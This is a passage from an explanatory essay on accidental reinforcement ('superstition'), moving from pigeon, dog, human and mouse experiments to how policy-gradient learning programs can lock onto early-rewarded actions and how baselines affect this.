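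The way the sequence formed and broke up supports Eldridge and colleagues' interpretation. Pigeons that learn two-part tasks for food also perform the parts out of order at first, and when the researchers stopped the food altogether, the sequence split into its two parts before both disappeared. One bird had kept making the trips through 20 sessions with food, but gave up both parts within a single session without it. The free meals were evidently keeping the trips going. They may have acted only as a cue, because during training each meal had signaled that it was time to go back to the sphere. But the effects of that training would have to be very durable for a cue alone to work through more than a thousand meals. The third bird's partial recovery is also hard to explain as a fading habit, though it is only one bird.

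### Responding usually falls

Most trained responses persist less than this when food becomes free. According to *Bridging the gap*, key pecking decreased in many of the experiments that made food free, often almost to zero. In a 1962 experiment that Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe describe in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), Appel and Hiss alternated periods of earned and free food. Their pigeons pecked at a high, stable rate when pecking earned the food, and at a low, declining rate when the food was free.

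This decline could be partly because food followed soon after a response less often, as with the mice that pressed less once their food was free. In 1981 Catania and Keller made the timing of earned food more like that of free food, partly by adding delays between pecks and the food they earned. Pigeons still pecked more when the food depended on pecking. The delays in the two arrangements may not have matched exactly, but the result suggests that the birds were sensitive to more than occasional long gaps between pecks and food.

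An animal can nearly stop making a response without losing it. Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, first got hungry pigeons to peck rapidly at a moving dot that came before food. They then delivered food without regard to the dot, and pecking dropped nearly to zero. When they stopped the food altogether, pecking returned at nearly 200 pecks a minute in each bird. The free food had suppressed pecking, perhaps because food at intervals produced other behavior that competed with it.

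Therapists use this suppressive effect in a treatment called noncontingent reinforcement. If a person's harmful behavior has been earning some reward, the therapist may deliver that reward on a timer instead. Some of these rewards may still follow the harmful behavior by chance, but *Bridging the gap* finds limited evidence that this keeps the behavior going, and the cases that do occur seem rare and short-lived. The pigeons that kept pecking for weeks were therefore unusual, and their persistence needs a more specific explanation than free reward alone.

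### People and useless buttons

In 1987 Ono tested whether free rewards would produce rituals in 20 undergraduates. Each sat in front of three large levers and received points on a counter, accompanied by a red lamp and a buzzer, at regular or irregular intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds. Nothing the students did affected the points, and nobody had asked them to do anything in particular. *Bridging the gap* counts only three of the 20 as having developed consistent superstitious behavior.

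Useless responses were more common when another response earned the reward. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons, only one of which ever produced rewards, and most people pressed both. The useless presses often continued because a rewarded press on the other button frequently came soon after them.

The schedule helps explain why. A reward became available every 30 seconds on average, at unpredictable times, and stayed available until the next press on the good button. If a person presses that button twice a second, each press has only about a 2 percent chance of earning a reward, because the reward must have become available in the last half-second. If the person first spends five seconds on the useless button, the next press on the good one has about a 15 percent chance. Switching between the buttons therefore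 seems to work, although doing nothing for five seconds would have worked just as well.

Cuellar mentions a similar effect in experiments that rewarded people for leaving a long enough pause between presses. Some of them filled the pause by operating extra buttons, though they could have earned the reward by just waiting.

Catania and Cutts tested their explanation with a changeover delay, which prevents a press on the good button from producing a reward until a set time has passed since the last press on the useless one. The delay is meant to keep a reward for one response from strengthening another, and it reduced or eliminated the useless presses. However, some people who had the delay from the start still developed more complicated superstitions.

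*Bridging the gap* objects that calling the extra presses superstitious assumes that reward had strengthened them. The changeover delay partly answers this objection, since it shows that the timing of rewards affected whether the presses continued. But the delay also meant that each useless press postponed any reward waiting on the other button, which gave people a real reason to stop. Closeness in time to reward probably mattered, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the postponement.

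Most of Catania and Cutts's participants pressed a useless button as well as the rewarded one, which is a case of misplaced credit. Ono tested chance coincidence by giving points regardless of what participants did, and three in 20 behaved superstitiously. The difference suggests that misplaced credit produces superstitious behavior in people more reliably, but it doesn't establish this, because the tasks differed in other ways. In particular, Catania and Cutts's participants had a response that worked, which gave them a reason to keep pressing buttons.

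People can also form a theory after a coincidence or two and act on it, so their behavior may persist without further accidental rewards. In an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, some participants tried to keep the word "good" on a screen and others tried to stop "bad" from appearing. The words came and went regardless of what they did. Those who saw "bad" only every six minutes, or never, were the most confident that they had found a method. Almost anything they tried would have seemed to work. However, their confidence is weak evidence of how accidental rewards affected their responding, which is what most pigeon experiments measure.

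### When a light seems to matter

An irrelevant signal can also come to control behavior that does earn food. In 1957 Morse and Skinner described this as a second type of superstition. A pigeon pecked an orange key for food that became available at varying times, every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour the key turned blue for four minutes. Although the blue light had no connection with the food schedule, pecking became consistently faster during it in some cases and dropped to a low rate in others.

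Morse and Skinner attributed both results to how often food arrived by chance during the blue light. If food arrived often, the bird would peck faster when it saw blue, and if food was scarce, it would slow down. They called the faster pecking a "positive sensory superstition" in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*.

With so few rewards, large differences between birds are likely. In ten hours the blue light would be on for 40 minutes, and a bird that pecked steadily would get an average of 1.3 meals while it was on. If food became available completely at random, about a quarter of such birds would get no meals during blue light, and nearly two-fifths would get at least two.

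Slow pecking in blue light could then sustain itself. Under this schedule, food that becomes available stays available until the bird pecks. A bird that has stopped pecking in blue will collect that food only after the key turns orange again, so it will keep finding none in blue. Faster pecking in blue doesn't sustain itself this way, because food still comes at the same average rate in both colors and the bird should gradually learn this.

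Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a white key that occasionally turned red, and food available about once a minute. Both birds pecked faster during the red light at some stages and slower at others, though one bird's response was quite stable while the other's kept changing direction. We would expect runs of luck to produce such changes within the same bird.

Cuellar attributed only part of this to luck, however. The birds had tended to slow down when the new light appeared, and when pecking stayed slow, he thought accidental rewards had mostly maintained that reaction. The objection about lit keys also applies here. A colored light that happens to coincide with food may make a pigeon peck through Pavlovian conditioning, without strengthening pecking as a response. The superstition would still arise by chance, but from a coincidence between the light and the food.

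### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

Animals might persist in this way simply because they can't tell events they cause from events that merely follow their behavior. Peter Killeen tested this in 1978 by having pigeons indicate whether they had turned off a light. The birds pecked a lit key in the center of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned it off, and sometimes it went off independently of the pecking. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right one earned food if the bird had turned off the center light, and pecking the left one earned food if it had not.

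On 80 to 90 percent of trials, Killeen's pigeons correctly indicated whether their peck had turned off a light, even though they had often pecked just before it went off by itself. The closer their last peck was to the light going off by itself, the more likely they were to choose the "I did it" key. They also favored whichever answer brought more reward. Killeen concluded that superstitious behavior comes from a bias toward responding as if one's behavior mattered, not from an inability to detect when it does.

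Suppose one pigeon is guessing, and chooses "I did it" on half the trials in which it caused the event and half the trials in which it didn't. Another chooses "I did it" on 95 percent of the trials in which it caused the event and half of the others. The second bird makes just as many false claims, but it can partly tell the two kinds of trial apart, and it leans toward "I did it" when it is unsure.

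Gomes-Ng and colleagues used two measures to separate detection from bias:

log d = ½ log [(correct ÷ wrong when the bird caused the event) × (correct ÷ wrong when it did not)]

log b = ½ log [("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" when the bird caused the event) × ("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" when it did not)]

Log d measures detection, and zero means chance performance. Log b measures bias, and a positive value means a preference for answering "I did it". The guessing pigeon scores zero on both. The other pigeon scores about 0.64 on both, because ½ log (95/5 × 50/50) = 0.64 in base-10 logarithms.

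Bias of this kind can be sensible. Suppose a pigeon's evidence indicates a 30 percent chance that it caused an event. "I didn't" is more likely to be correct, but if a correct "I did it" earns three units of food and a correct "I didn't" earns one, "I did it" earns more on average (0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units, compared with 0.7). A hungry bird may also do well to keep pecking on a small chance that pecking matters, since a peck takes little effort and a missed meal does more harm.

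In Killeen's main test the event was a light going off, whereas Skinner's birds received food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues therefore gave six pigeons the same kind of task with three different events: the key going dark, three seconds of food, or a three-second blackout. In half the trials the first peck after a variable wait produced the event, and in the other half the event occurred as soon as the wait ended. Each session had up to 80 trials, and correct answers earned food half the time.

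The birds were most accurate when the key simply went dark, less accurate after a blackout, and close to chance after food. Repeating the trials they got wrong, with only the correct key lit, barely helped. Longer training that began with only the correct answer available raised accuracy somewhat, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the birds were still less accurate after food than after the key went dark.

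The pigeons showed no general preference for the "I did it" key. All six favored the right-hand key, perhaps because the perches made it easier to reach. That key meant "I didn't" for three birds and "I did it" for the other three, so the same preference made half the birds look skeptical and the other half superstitious. Gomes-Ng and colleagues agree with Killeen that animals behave superstitiously when something biases them toward doing so. They argue that if the pigeons had generally credited themselves with the food, all six should have leaned toward "I did it".

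Yet the poor accuracy after food is a problem for the claim that detection is not the issue, because most superstition experiments use food. The pigeons may simply forget. Killeen and Smith found in 1984 that pigeons' reports became less accurate as the meal became longer, and they suggested that eating speeds up forgetting. Gomes-Ng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a pigeon may remember its answer by turning toward the correct key but has to turn away to eat. Blackouts lasted as long as the food but did not require the bird to move, which could explain why accuracy was better after them. On either explanation, a pigeon might detect what caused the food when it arrives but be unable to report it three seconds later.

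Neither result rules out accidental reinforcement. In Skinner's account, food strengthens whatever behavior came just before it, whether or not the pigeon believes it produced the food. A bird could therefore report correctly that it had not caused a meal and still peck more afterward. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure whether each free meal changes the bird's next few pecks, and whether the change is smaller when the bird correctly reports that the meal was free.

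## Late and badly timed rewards in animal training

A dog trainer rewards a particular act, whereas the clock in Skinner's experiment delivered food regardless of behavior. But the treat takes time to arrive, and anything the dog does in the meantime happens closer to the treat than the act the trainer meant to reward. If reinforcement depends on closeness in time, a trainer who gives the treat late will strengthen the intended behavior less and may strengthen another behavior more.

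### Dividing the credit for one treat

Suppose a dog sits on command, stands up a second later, barks a second after that, and gets its treat one second after the bark. Psychologists describe the effect of such gaps with a delay gradient, a curve that shows how much less a reward strengthens a behavior as the time between them grows. A simple version is:

credit = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the number of seconds between the act and the treat, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for credit to fall by half. The half-lives below are only illustrative.

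| Act | Time before the treat | Credit with a half-life of 1 second | Credit with a half-life of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit | 3 s | 0.125 | 0.81 |
| Stand | 2 s | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Bark | 1 s | 0.5 | 0.93 |

With the shorter half-life, the bark gets four times as much credit as the sit, which receives a seventh of the total. The longer half-life makes the shares nearly equal, but the sit still gets the least. If the treat had arrived half a second after the sit, before the dog stood up, the sit would have received a credit of 0.71 under the shorter half-life, and the other two acts would have received none.

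Repetition can correct this, because the dog sits before every treat but may not always bark. If it barks in one gap out of five, barking gets an average of 0.1 per treat on the steeper curve, slightly less than the sit's 0.125. The two are equal at one gap in four. But each rewarded bark makes another more likely, so an early run of barks could take the dog past that point. The dog must still sit to get the treat, so it may end up sitting, standing and barking every time. The bark would then have misplaced credit, like the spin before the sit.

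### Delay in the laboratory

Most experiments on delayed reward have used rats and pigeons. *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs* (Browne, 2015) summarizes some of them, drawing partly on a 2010 review by Lattal. Rats have learned to press a lever when food came as much as 32 seconds later, and pigeons have learned to peck a key with a 30-second delay. Delays generally slow learning and reduce how often animals respond afterward.

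Such long delays rule out a very steep gradient as the whole explanation. If credit halved with each second of delay, a peck 30 seconds before food would get about a billionth of full credit. The real curve may have a long tail. A bare laboratory chamber also offers an animal little else to do, so fewer other acts compete for the credit.

In some experiments the actual delay is also shorter than the planned one. If a rat's lever press starts a 30-second wait for food and the rat presses again after 28 seconds, the food comes only two seconds after the latest press. To prevent this, experimenters can use a resetting delay, in which every new press restarts the wait. But a rat that presses every 20 seconds would then never be fed. Rats may therefore press less under a resetting delay partly because pressing postpones the food, as well as because late food has a weaker effect.

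Animals learn much faster from delayed food when there is a signal during the delay. In a signaled delay, a tone or light begins as soon as the animal responds. In an unsignaled delay, nothing changes between the response and the food. Browne cites experiments in which rats with a signal learned faster and responded more than rats that faced the same delay without one. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* describes a task in which rats had to learn to tell two things apart. They needed about 20 trials with an immediate signal that food was coming, but a median of 580 with an unsignaled five-second delay.

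The usual explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. The signal then rewards the response immediately, even though the food is late. Dog trainers use the same principle when they say "good" before reaching for a treat.

### Late food for dogs

Browne filmed 15 owners and their dogs at beginners' training classes. The owners gave 1,810 usable commands to sit or lie down, and the dogs obeyed 53 percent of them. Well over half of the correct responses earned no praise or food. When owners did reward the dog, they gave praise after 0.62 seconds on average and food after 0.98 seconds. Some owners were much slower, and the slowest averaged 2.34 seconds for food.

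One owner repeatedly rewarded a dog for the wrong position because it had gone from sitting to lying down while it waited. Trainers warn about exactly this mistake, but Browne noticed it only in passing and did not measure whether the dog became more likely to lie down when told to sit. In a 2009 study by Yamamoto and colleagues, delays also led to rewards for wrong responses, but the study delayed the commands as well, so the effect of late rewards can't be isolated from its results.

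In the class observations, owners whose dogs obeyed more often took longer to praise them. Browne suggests that people may reward a beginner dog at once but expect a more experienced one to hold its position, in which case obedience would cause the delay. The observations covered only 15 owners and did not control what they did, so the correlation can't show whether the timing of praise affects obedience.

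Browne therefore tested delay directly in 60 dogs. Each dog could explore a pen containing two boxes. When it put its head into one of them, it broke an infrared beam, and a machine sounded a beep and released food into a dish. The dogs had already learned that the beep meant food. Browne varied the timing of the beep and the food, with 20 dogs in each group:

| Beep | Food | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn | Responses per minute after learning |
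|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Immediate | 12 of 20 | 9 min 18 s | 15.9 |
| After 1 s | After 1 s | 5 of 20 | 24 min 38 s | 9.8 |
| Immediate | After 1 s | 8 of 20 | 29 min 52 s | 11.2 |

A one-second delay appears to have more than halved the number of dogs that learned. But with such small groups, the difference among the three was not statistically significant. If timing made no difference, results at least this uneven would still occur about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.079). Browne then removed the delay for the 15 dogs that had failed to learn when both signals were late, and six of them learned, usually within a few minutes. This supports the idea that the delay had held them back, although by then they had also spent more time in the pen.

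Waiting for food lowers the response rate by itself, so the fall in rate is an imperfect measure of how keen the dogs were. A dog that responds 15.9 times a minute spends 3.8 seconds on each response and the food that follows. If it has to wait one more second each time, its rate drops to 12.6 a minute even if it is just as keen. This accounts for about half of the difference between the first two groups.

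Lord (2012), in *Dog Behaviour*, found a similar effect in three studies that rewarded dogs for touching a wand with their noses. Delaying the reward by two seconds slowed learning in all three studies and, in some cases, prevented it.

None of this shows that the dogs learned a useless behavior instead. Most of the dogs that failed in Browne's pen lay down and rested. They had received few rewards, so other behaviors had little chance of being reinforced. A trainer who keeps coaxing a dog and rewarding it late would create many more such chances. A controlled test of this would have to record what the dog does during each delay and whether it does more of that later.

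Browne's successful dogs also show why a strange habit is not enough to identify accidental reinforcement. Two of them broke the beam with the long hair on their ears or necks instead of their heads, and another chewed the edge of the box. Each of these habits produced the food, but an observer who did not know about the beam might have called them superstitious.

### What a click adds

Many trainers try to solve the problem of late food with a clicker, a small noisemaker they sound the moment the animal does the right thing. They first pair the click with food until the animal expects food after a click. In the earlier example, suppose the click coincides with the sit and is worth half as much as a treat. The sit then gets 0.5 from the click and 0.125 from the late treat, or 0.625 in all. This is more than the bark gets, but the bark still gets 0.5 from the late treat, so even a well-timed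 click would not make late food harmless.

Controlled trials have mostly found no advantage for the clicker. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) describes three experiments with untrained shelter puppies. In each, one group got food alone, another heard the made-up word "chee" before the food, and a third heard a click before it. In the food-only group, the trainer silently thought "chee" before each early treat to keep the timing similar.

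In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer periods. The puppies that got food alone sat for longer than those that heard the word. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. In the second, 75 puppies learned to touch a cone while the trainer moved farther away, up to nearly six meters. This should have favored the clicker, since the trainer had to walk back to deliver the food. The clicker group got slightly further on average, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

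The third experiment tested the common belief that a click helps an animal learn exactly which act is correct. Ninety puppies had to touch particular wooden blocks in a row of five, and fewer blocks counted as correct as they progressed. Again the three groups did about equally well. Each experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but could have missed a small benefit.

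Earlier trials had similar results. *Function matters*, a review of clicker research, lists five studies, four of which found that adding a click to food neither sped up learning nor improved performance. In one of those four, 51 dogs learned to open a bread box by pushing up its handle, and food alone worked as well as food with a click or with praise. The fifth study found an advantage, but it also used a tone after mistakes, and the tone may have caused the improvement.

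The miniature pigs in *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning* are a partial exception. Pigs trained with a clicker learned to fetch in fewer trials than pigs trained with a spoken word, though the word-trained pigs later did better at choosing the correct object. As Gilchrist and colleagues point out, no pigs were trained with food alone, so the click may have helped, or the word may have been a poor signal, as it seems to have been for the puppies learning to sit.

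These results are hard to reconcile with the rats that needed 580 trials without a signal. *Function matters* suggests that the food in clicker trials came so soon after the behavior that a click added little. This can't fully explain the results for Gilchrist's puppies, whose food took between 2.5 and 4 seconds on average to arrive, longer than the delays that hindered dogs in the other experiments.

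A better explanation may be that people give signals without meaning to. When Browne filmed owners training their dogs, the owners made some movement, such as raising a hand, before giving any deliberate feedback in 75 percent of trials. The movement came an average of 0.31 seconds after the dog's response, sooner than praise usually did. A puppy that sees the trainer reach for the food may therefore already have a marker, which a click would only duplicate. Browne's machine gave no such clues. When it delivered food late, 8 of 20 dogs succeeded with an immediate beep, compared with 5 of 20 without one. The difference is in the expected direction but amounts to only three dogs.

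A click can also keep a behavior going after the food has stopped. Gilchrist and colleagues describe an experiment in which dogs learned to touch a cone for either food alone or a click and food. The experimenters then withheld the food but kept clicking for the dogs trained with clicks, and those dogs took longer to stop touching the cone. A careless click may therefore strengthen whatever the animal happens to be doing, as a careless treat can.

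### When free rewards keep a problem going

A clear practical case of accidental reinforcement comes from a treatment that gives people free rewards on a timer to reduce harmful behavior. *Variable-Time Reinforcement Schedules in the Treatment of Socially Maintained Problem Behavior* (Van Camp, Lerman and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1997 case in which Vollmer and colleagues treated a person whose aggression had been earning magazines. They began giving the magazines on a schedule, but the aggression continued at a high level.

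In their records, aggression often occurred in the ten seconds before a magazine was due, so the free magazines were still following aggression, much as the earned ones had. Vollmer and colleagues then had the therapist hold back any magazine that came due while the person was being aggressive, and the aggression fell.

This evidence is much better than a trainer's recollection, because the researchers recorded the timing and then changed it, but it leaves some doubt. Aggression might have peaked before each delivery because the person was waiting impatiently, even if the previous magazine had not strengthened it. Besides breaking up the coincidences, the remedy also penalized aggression, just as the changeover delay penalized useless button presses. Either way, the free magazines at most maintained a behavior the person already had.

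Laboratory studies suggest that free food is more likely to reinforce a response by accident when it comes at regular intervals than at irregular ones. An animal that has learned when food is due often responds fastest just before it arrives, so free food given at those same times keeps following the response. Van Camp and colleagues compared regular and irregular timing in two people with severe developmental disabilities, and both schedules reduced the problem behavior.

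One of them, a 13-year-old boy called Roger in the study, had been hitting and kicking to get a dish scrubber he liked to handle. The researchers measured how long he usually took to become aggressive after losing it, and at first returned it at about that interval, 14 seconds on the regular schedule and 22 on the irregular one. Many of the early deliveries could easily have followed an aggressive act. His aggression decreased anyway, probably because he soon got the scrubber so often that he had little reason to fight for it. As he became less aggressive, there were also fewer chances for accidental reinforcement.

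Free-reward treatment seems to reinforce problem behavior by accident only rarely. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes an audience member at a 1997 conference who dismissed the treatment as unrealistic, apparently expecting accidental reinforcement. In a later series of 27 applications, the treatment generally worked for behavior that other people's reactions had maintained. When researchers did report accidental reinforcement, they quickly ended it by withholding rewards that would have followed the problem behavior.

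Two experiments by Rey and colleagues looked for the effect in college students. In the first, rewards came at irregular times regardless of what the students did. Three of nine students responded more for a while, but the increase didn't return when the researchers repeated the condition. In the second, rewards happened to follow a response more often than not in a single session for four of nine students, and this did not recur either. These chance pairings were brief and left no lasting habit. As in most clinical studies, the researchers tracked only a few chosen responses, so they could have missed a ritual they weren't measuring.

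### Which movements dopamine strengthens

Tracking everything an animal does would solve that problem. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this with mice. Each mouse wore a small wireless motion sensor, and software sorted its spontaneous movements into about 35 types. The researchers chose one type as the target. Whenever the mouse made that movement, a flash of light inside its brain activated neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps rewards strengthen behavior. The flash produced a surge of dopamine similar to that from a taste of sugar.

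This arrangement avoids two of the problems in the pigeon experiments. The reward arrived almost immediately, and the mouse did not have to go anywhere or eat anything to get it, so the results did not depend on how mice behave around a food hopper. Ten control mice had the same implants and received the same light, but lacked the protein that makes the neurons respond to light.

In the 15 mice whose neurons did respond, the target movement became more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations. Other movements that had not triggered stimulation also became more frequent. Some resembled the target, and others tended to occur in the few seconds before it. Movements very unlike the target became less common. The control mice showed no such changes.

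Software errors can't explain the extra movements, since the software triggered the light for the wrong movement only about once in 98,000 times. If a mouse usually turns its head before the target movement, it will turn its head more often just because it is making the target movement more often. But by the same reasoning, whatever it usually does afterward should increase too. Tang and colleagues found that sequences became more frequent early in training if they usually came during the stimulation or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not if they usually came after it. This is what one would expect if dopamine strengthens recent behavior, including behavior that did not produce it.

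Tang and colleagues think that active connections between neurons keep a temporary "eligibility trace", which dopamine can turn into a lasting change if it arrives within a few seconds. On this account, movements made shortly before the rewarded one increase because their traces are still there when the dopamine arrives. Similar movements increase because they use overlapping groups of neurons, so strengthening one would partly strengthen the others.

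With more stimulations, most of this excess disappeared. Some movements that were moderately similar to the target became more common at first and then declined, and by the third day the target was the most common movement. Only the target produced dopamine every time, so it kept becoming more frequent while similar movements went unrewarded. When the researchers made a very different movement trigger the light, the mice learned that one in the same way, and the first returned to its original frequency. When they gave the same average number of stimulations at random times, the second movement declined too.

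The result suggests that accidental reinforcement is a normal early stage of learning, and that repetition corrects it unless the useless act always accompanies the rewarded one.

A further experiment shows how animals might learn across longer gaps. Fifteen mice had to make one particular movement and later a second, and could do anything in between. The dopamine came right after the second movement, so the reward for the first was always late. Fourteen of the mice learned the pair, but those that had naturally left longer gaps between the two movements learned more slowly.

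In the slow learners, the second movement became precise first. The gap between the movements then shortened, and performance often jumped once the gap was typically below two to four seconds. The first movement became precise only after that. The mice had in effect brought the first movement close enough to the reward for the reward to strengthen it. A trainer can't count on this when a treat is late, because a dog can't shorten the delay between its sit and the treat by sitting more quickly.

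Stimulating dopamine neurons also does not always affect behavior the way a reward does. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, stimulation was enough to make seven mice poke their noses into a port for more, but it did not reproduce the effect of real rewards on their choices in a more complex task. In that task, the mice seem to have used rewards as evidence about which option was currently being rewarded. An animal that learns this way could change its behavior after a badly timed treat even if the treat did not strengthen its most recent action.

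## Simple learning programs that settle on an early rewarded action

Pigeons, dogs and mice bring existing habits to an experiment, which makes it hard to tell how much of a ritual comes from accidental rewards. A program, however, can start with no preference. In the simplest artificial version of Skinner's cage, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, and receives a reward of 1 after every choice. The contingency between action and reward is zero, so any lasting preference must come from the order in which the program happened to choose the actions.

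### Two actions that always pay

The program keeps a score for each action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters. If d is A's score minus B's, the probability of choosing A is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When the scores are equal, d is 0 and p is 0.5.

After each choice the program adjusts its scores by policy gradient, the family of methods behind much of modern reinforcement learning. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, makes the action just taken more probable, by an amount that depends on the reward:

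change in a score = a × reward × slope

Here a is the step size. The slope measures how quickly the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as that score rises. When the program chooses A, the slope is 1 − p for A's score and −(1 − p) for B's. With a reward of 1, A's score therefore goes up by a(1 − p) and B's goes down by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to B, which gives two rules:

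- Choosing A raises d by 2a(1 − p).
- Choosing B lowers d by 2ap.

The program chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the average change in d is:

p × 2a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2ap = 0

On average, then, the rewards favor neither action, but the probabilities can still shift substantially in a single run. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the program chooses A three times in a row. The probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.62, then 0.71, then 0.76. If rewards had no effect, the first three choices would be identical a quarter of the time. With this program they are identical 44 percent of the time, because each choice makes the same choice more likely. Neuringer's pigeons kept pecking after three earned meals, and three rewards are enough to give this program a clear preference too.

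If B comes up on the fourth choice, the probability of A drops to 0.60, which more than undoes the last two gains. On that choice, B is about a third as likely as A but moves the scores about three times as far, so the average change is zero. Nothing pulls the program back toward even odds, so d wanders, and among many such programs about half come to favor each action.

The preference can become very strong. After 100 straight choices of A, the chance of choosing B is about 1 percent. But the preference is never permanent, because the chance of B falls only in inverse proportion to the number of choices, which is slow enough that B is certain to come up again eventually. With unlimited time, the program would keep switching between the two actions forever, but the waits between switches would tend to grow. If training stopped after a few thousand choices, the program would probably seem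 to have settled on one action.

The program reproduces Skinner's feedback loop without a pigeon. Like the box of colored beads, it shows that the loop can work in principle, but it provides little evidence about pigeons.

### Subtracting a baseline

Most practical versions of policy gradient subtract a reference level, called a baseline, from the reward before each update, so the program responds to how much better or worse the reward was than that level. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action just chosen leaves the average update unchanged, and a well-chosen one reduces the noise in the updates.

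In the two-action box, a baseline of 1 removes the effect. Every reward minus the baseline is zero, so the scores never change and the program keeps choosing at random. But a program that had to estimate the baseline from experience would start with a wrong estimate, so the first few rewards could still make it favor one action.

Subtracting the average is less effective if the rewards vary by luck. Suppose each choice earns 1 or 0 on a coin toss, regardless of the action. The average reward is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves +0.5 or −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, a lucky first choice of A raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.56, and an unlucky one lowers it to 0.44. Subtracting the average halves the variance of each change in d compared with using the raw rewards, but the remaining luck still makes the scores drift.

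The coin-flip version is also closer to what people usually mean by superstition. Without a baseline, the program strengthens anything it does, but with one, it strengthens actions that chance happened to reward and weakens the others it tried. Language models trained on random rewards could develop arbitrary preferences in the same way.

### Programs that commit too early

Some algorithms commit to an early choice much faster than REINFORCE does. One of them, natural policy gradient, rescales each update according to how strongly the scores affect the policy's probabilities. In the two-action box, this means dividing by the probability of the action chosen. Choosing A raises d by a/p and choosing B lowers it by a/(1 − p), so the average change is still zero.

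With a step size of 0.5, three early choices of A now raise its probability to 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91. Each further choice of A raises d by at least 0.5 and cuts the chance of B by roughly 40 percent, which is fast enough that the program may never choose B. Multiplying the probabilities along the whole sequence shows that about 24 percent of runs choose A every time. Another 24 percent choose only B, so nearly half of all runs never try one of the two actions.

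In this box the early commitment loses no reward, since both actions are rewarded equally. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proved that a program can also commit to an action with a lower reward. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The program uses natural policy gradient with a fixed negative baseline, such as −1. Subtracting −1 from each reward in effect adds a response-independent reward of 1 to every choice, so the program learns as if the worse action had given 1 and the better one 2.

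Under these conditions, the program has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever, whatever the step size. The 24 percent calculated above applies here too, because a sequence of unrewarded choices produces exactly the same updates as a sequence of choices with a reward of 1. Chung and colleagues ran the program 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. It got stuck on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

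They called this behavior "committal" because the program quickly becomes almost certain to repeat what it has already done, whether or not that was a good choice. With a high baseline, most rewards fall below the baseline, so the program becomes less likely to repeat its last action and keeps trying others. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, any fixed baseline between the two values keeps the program from settling on the worthless action, because that action loses probability whenever the program chooses it.

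Reducing noise is not enough to prevent a program from settling early on a worse action. In a problem with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimized the noise could still leave the program stuck on the second-best action. A noisier baseline, set between the two highest rewards, guaranteed that the program would find the best action.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that required many steps. A program had to cross a grid of four rooms, where the nearer goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest was worth 1. Over 50 runs, lower baselines made the program's choices predictable sooner and tended to leave it with a worse route. With the lowest baseline, it eventually could not reach any goal within the time limit. The proofs do not cover this kind of task, but the experiment suggests that the problem also occurs when a task requires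 a series of choices.

### How fast is too fast

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea of committal behavior into a number. Imagine that a program chooses the same action every time, and look at how quickly the chance of choosing anything else falls. The committal rate is the largest α for which that chance shrinks at least as fast as:

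1 / t^α

where t is the number of choices so far. A higher rate means that the program abandons the alternatives sooner.

If the chance of trying something else on choice t is 1/t, the chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum grows without limit, so the program is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance falls as 1/t², the sum is finite and the program may never try anything else. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of finding the best action only if its committal rate (the power of t in these examples) is at most 1 for every worse action.

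| Method | Committal rate | Can it choose a worse action forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | No |
| Natural policy gradient without a baseline | Infinite | Yes |
| Natural policy gradient minus the policy's own average reward | 1 | No |

The last row comes from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023). When a program almost always chooses one action, its average reward is almost the same as that action's reward. Subtracting the average as a baseline then leaves very little, so further choices of the action hardly strengthen it. The baseline works because it makes the updates less aggressive as the program becomes more certain. Noise reduction can't explain why it works, because the noise in the updates can grow without limit with or without the baseline.

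The 2021 analysis assumes that each action always gives the same positive reward, that one action is better than all the others, and that the program learns only from actions it chose with its current policy. The 2023 proof allows noisy rewards, but it requires a step size that shrinks as the policy settles and a baseline equal to the policy's true average reward, which a real program would have to estimate. A low committal rate does not guarantee success, because a program that never changed its scores would have a rate of zero and learn nothing.

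Plain policy gradient has stronger guarantees. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that in bandit problems, where each choice affects only the reward that immediately follows, it keeps trying every action and therefore ends up with the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this guarantee to any constant step size.

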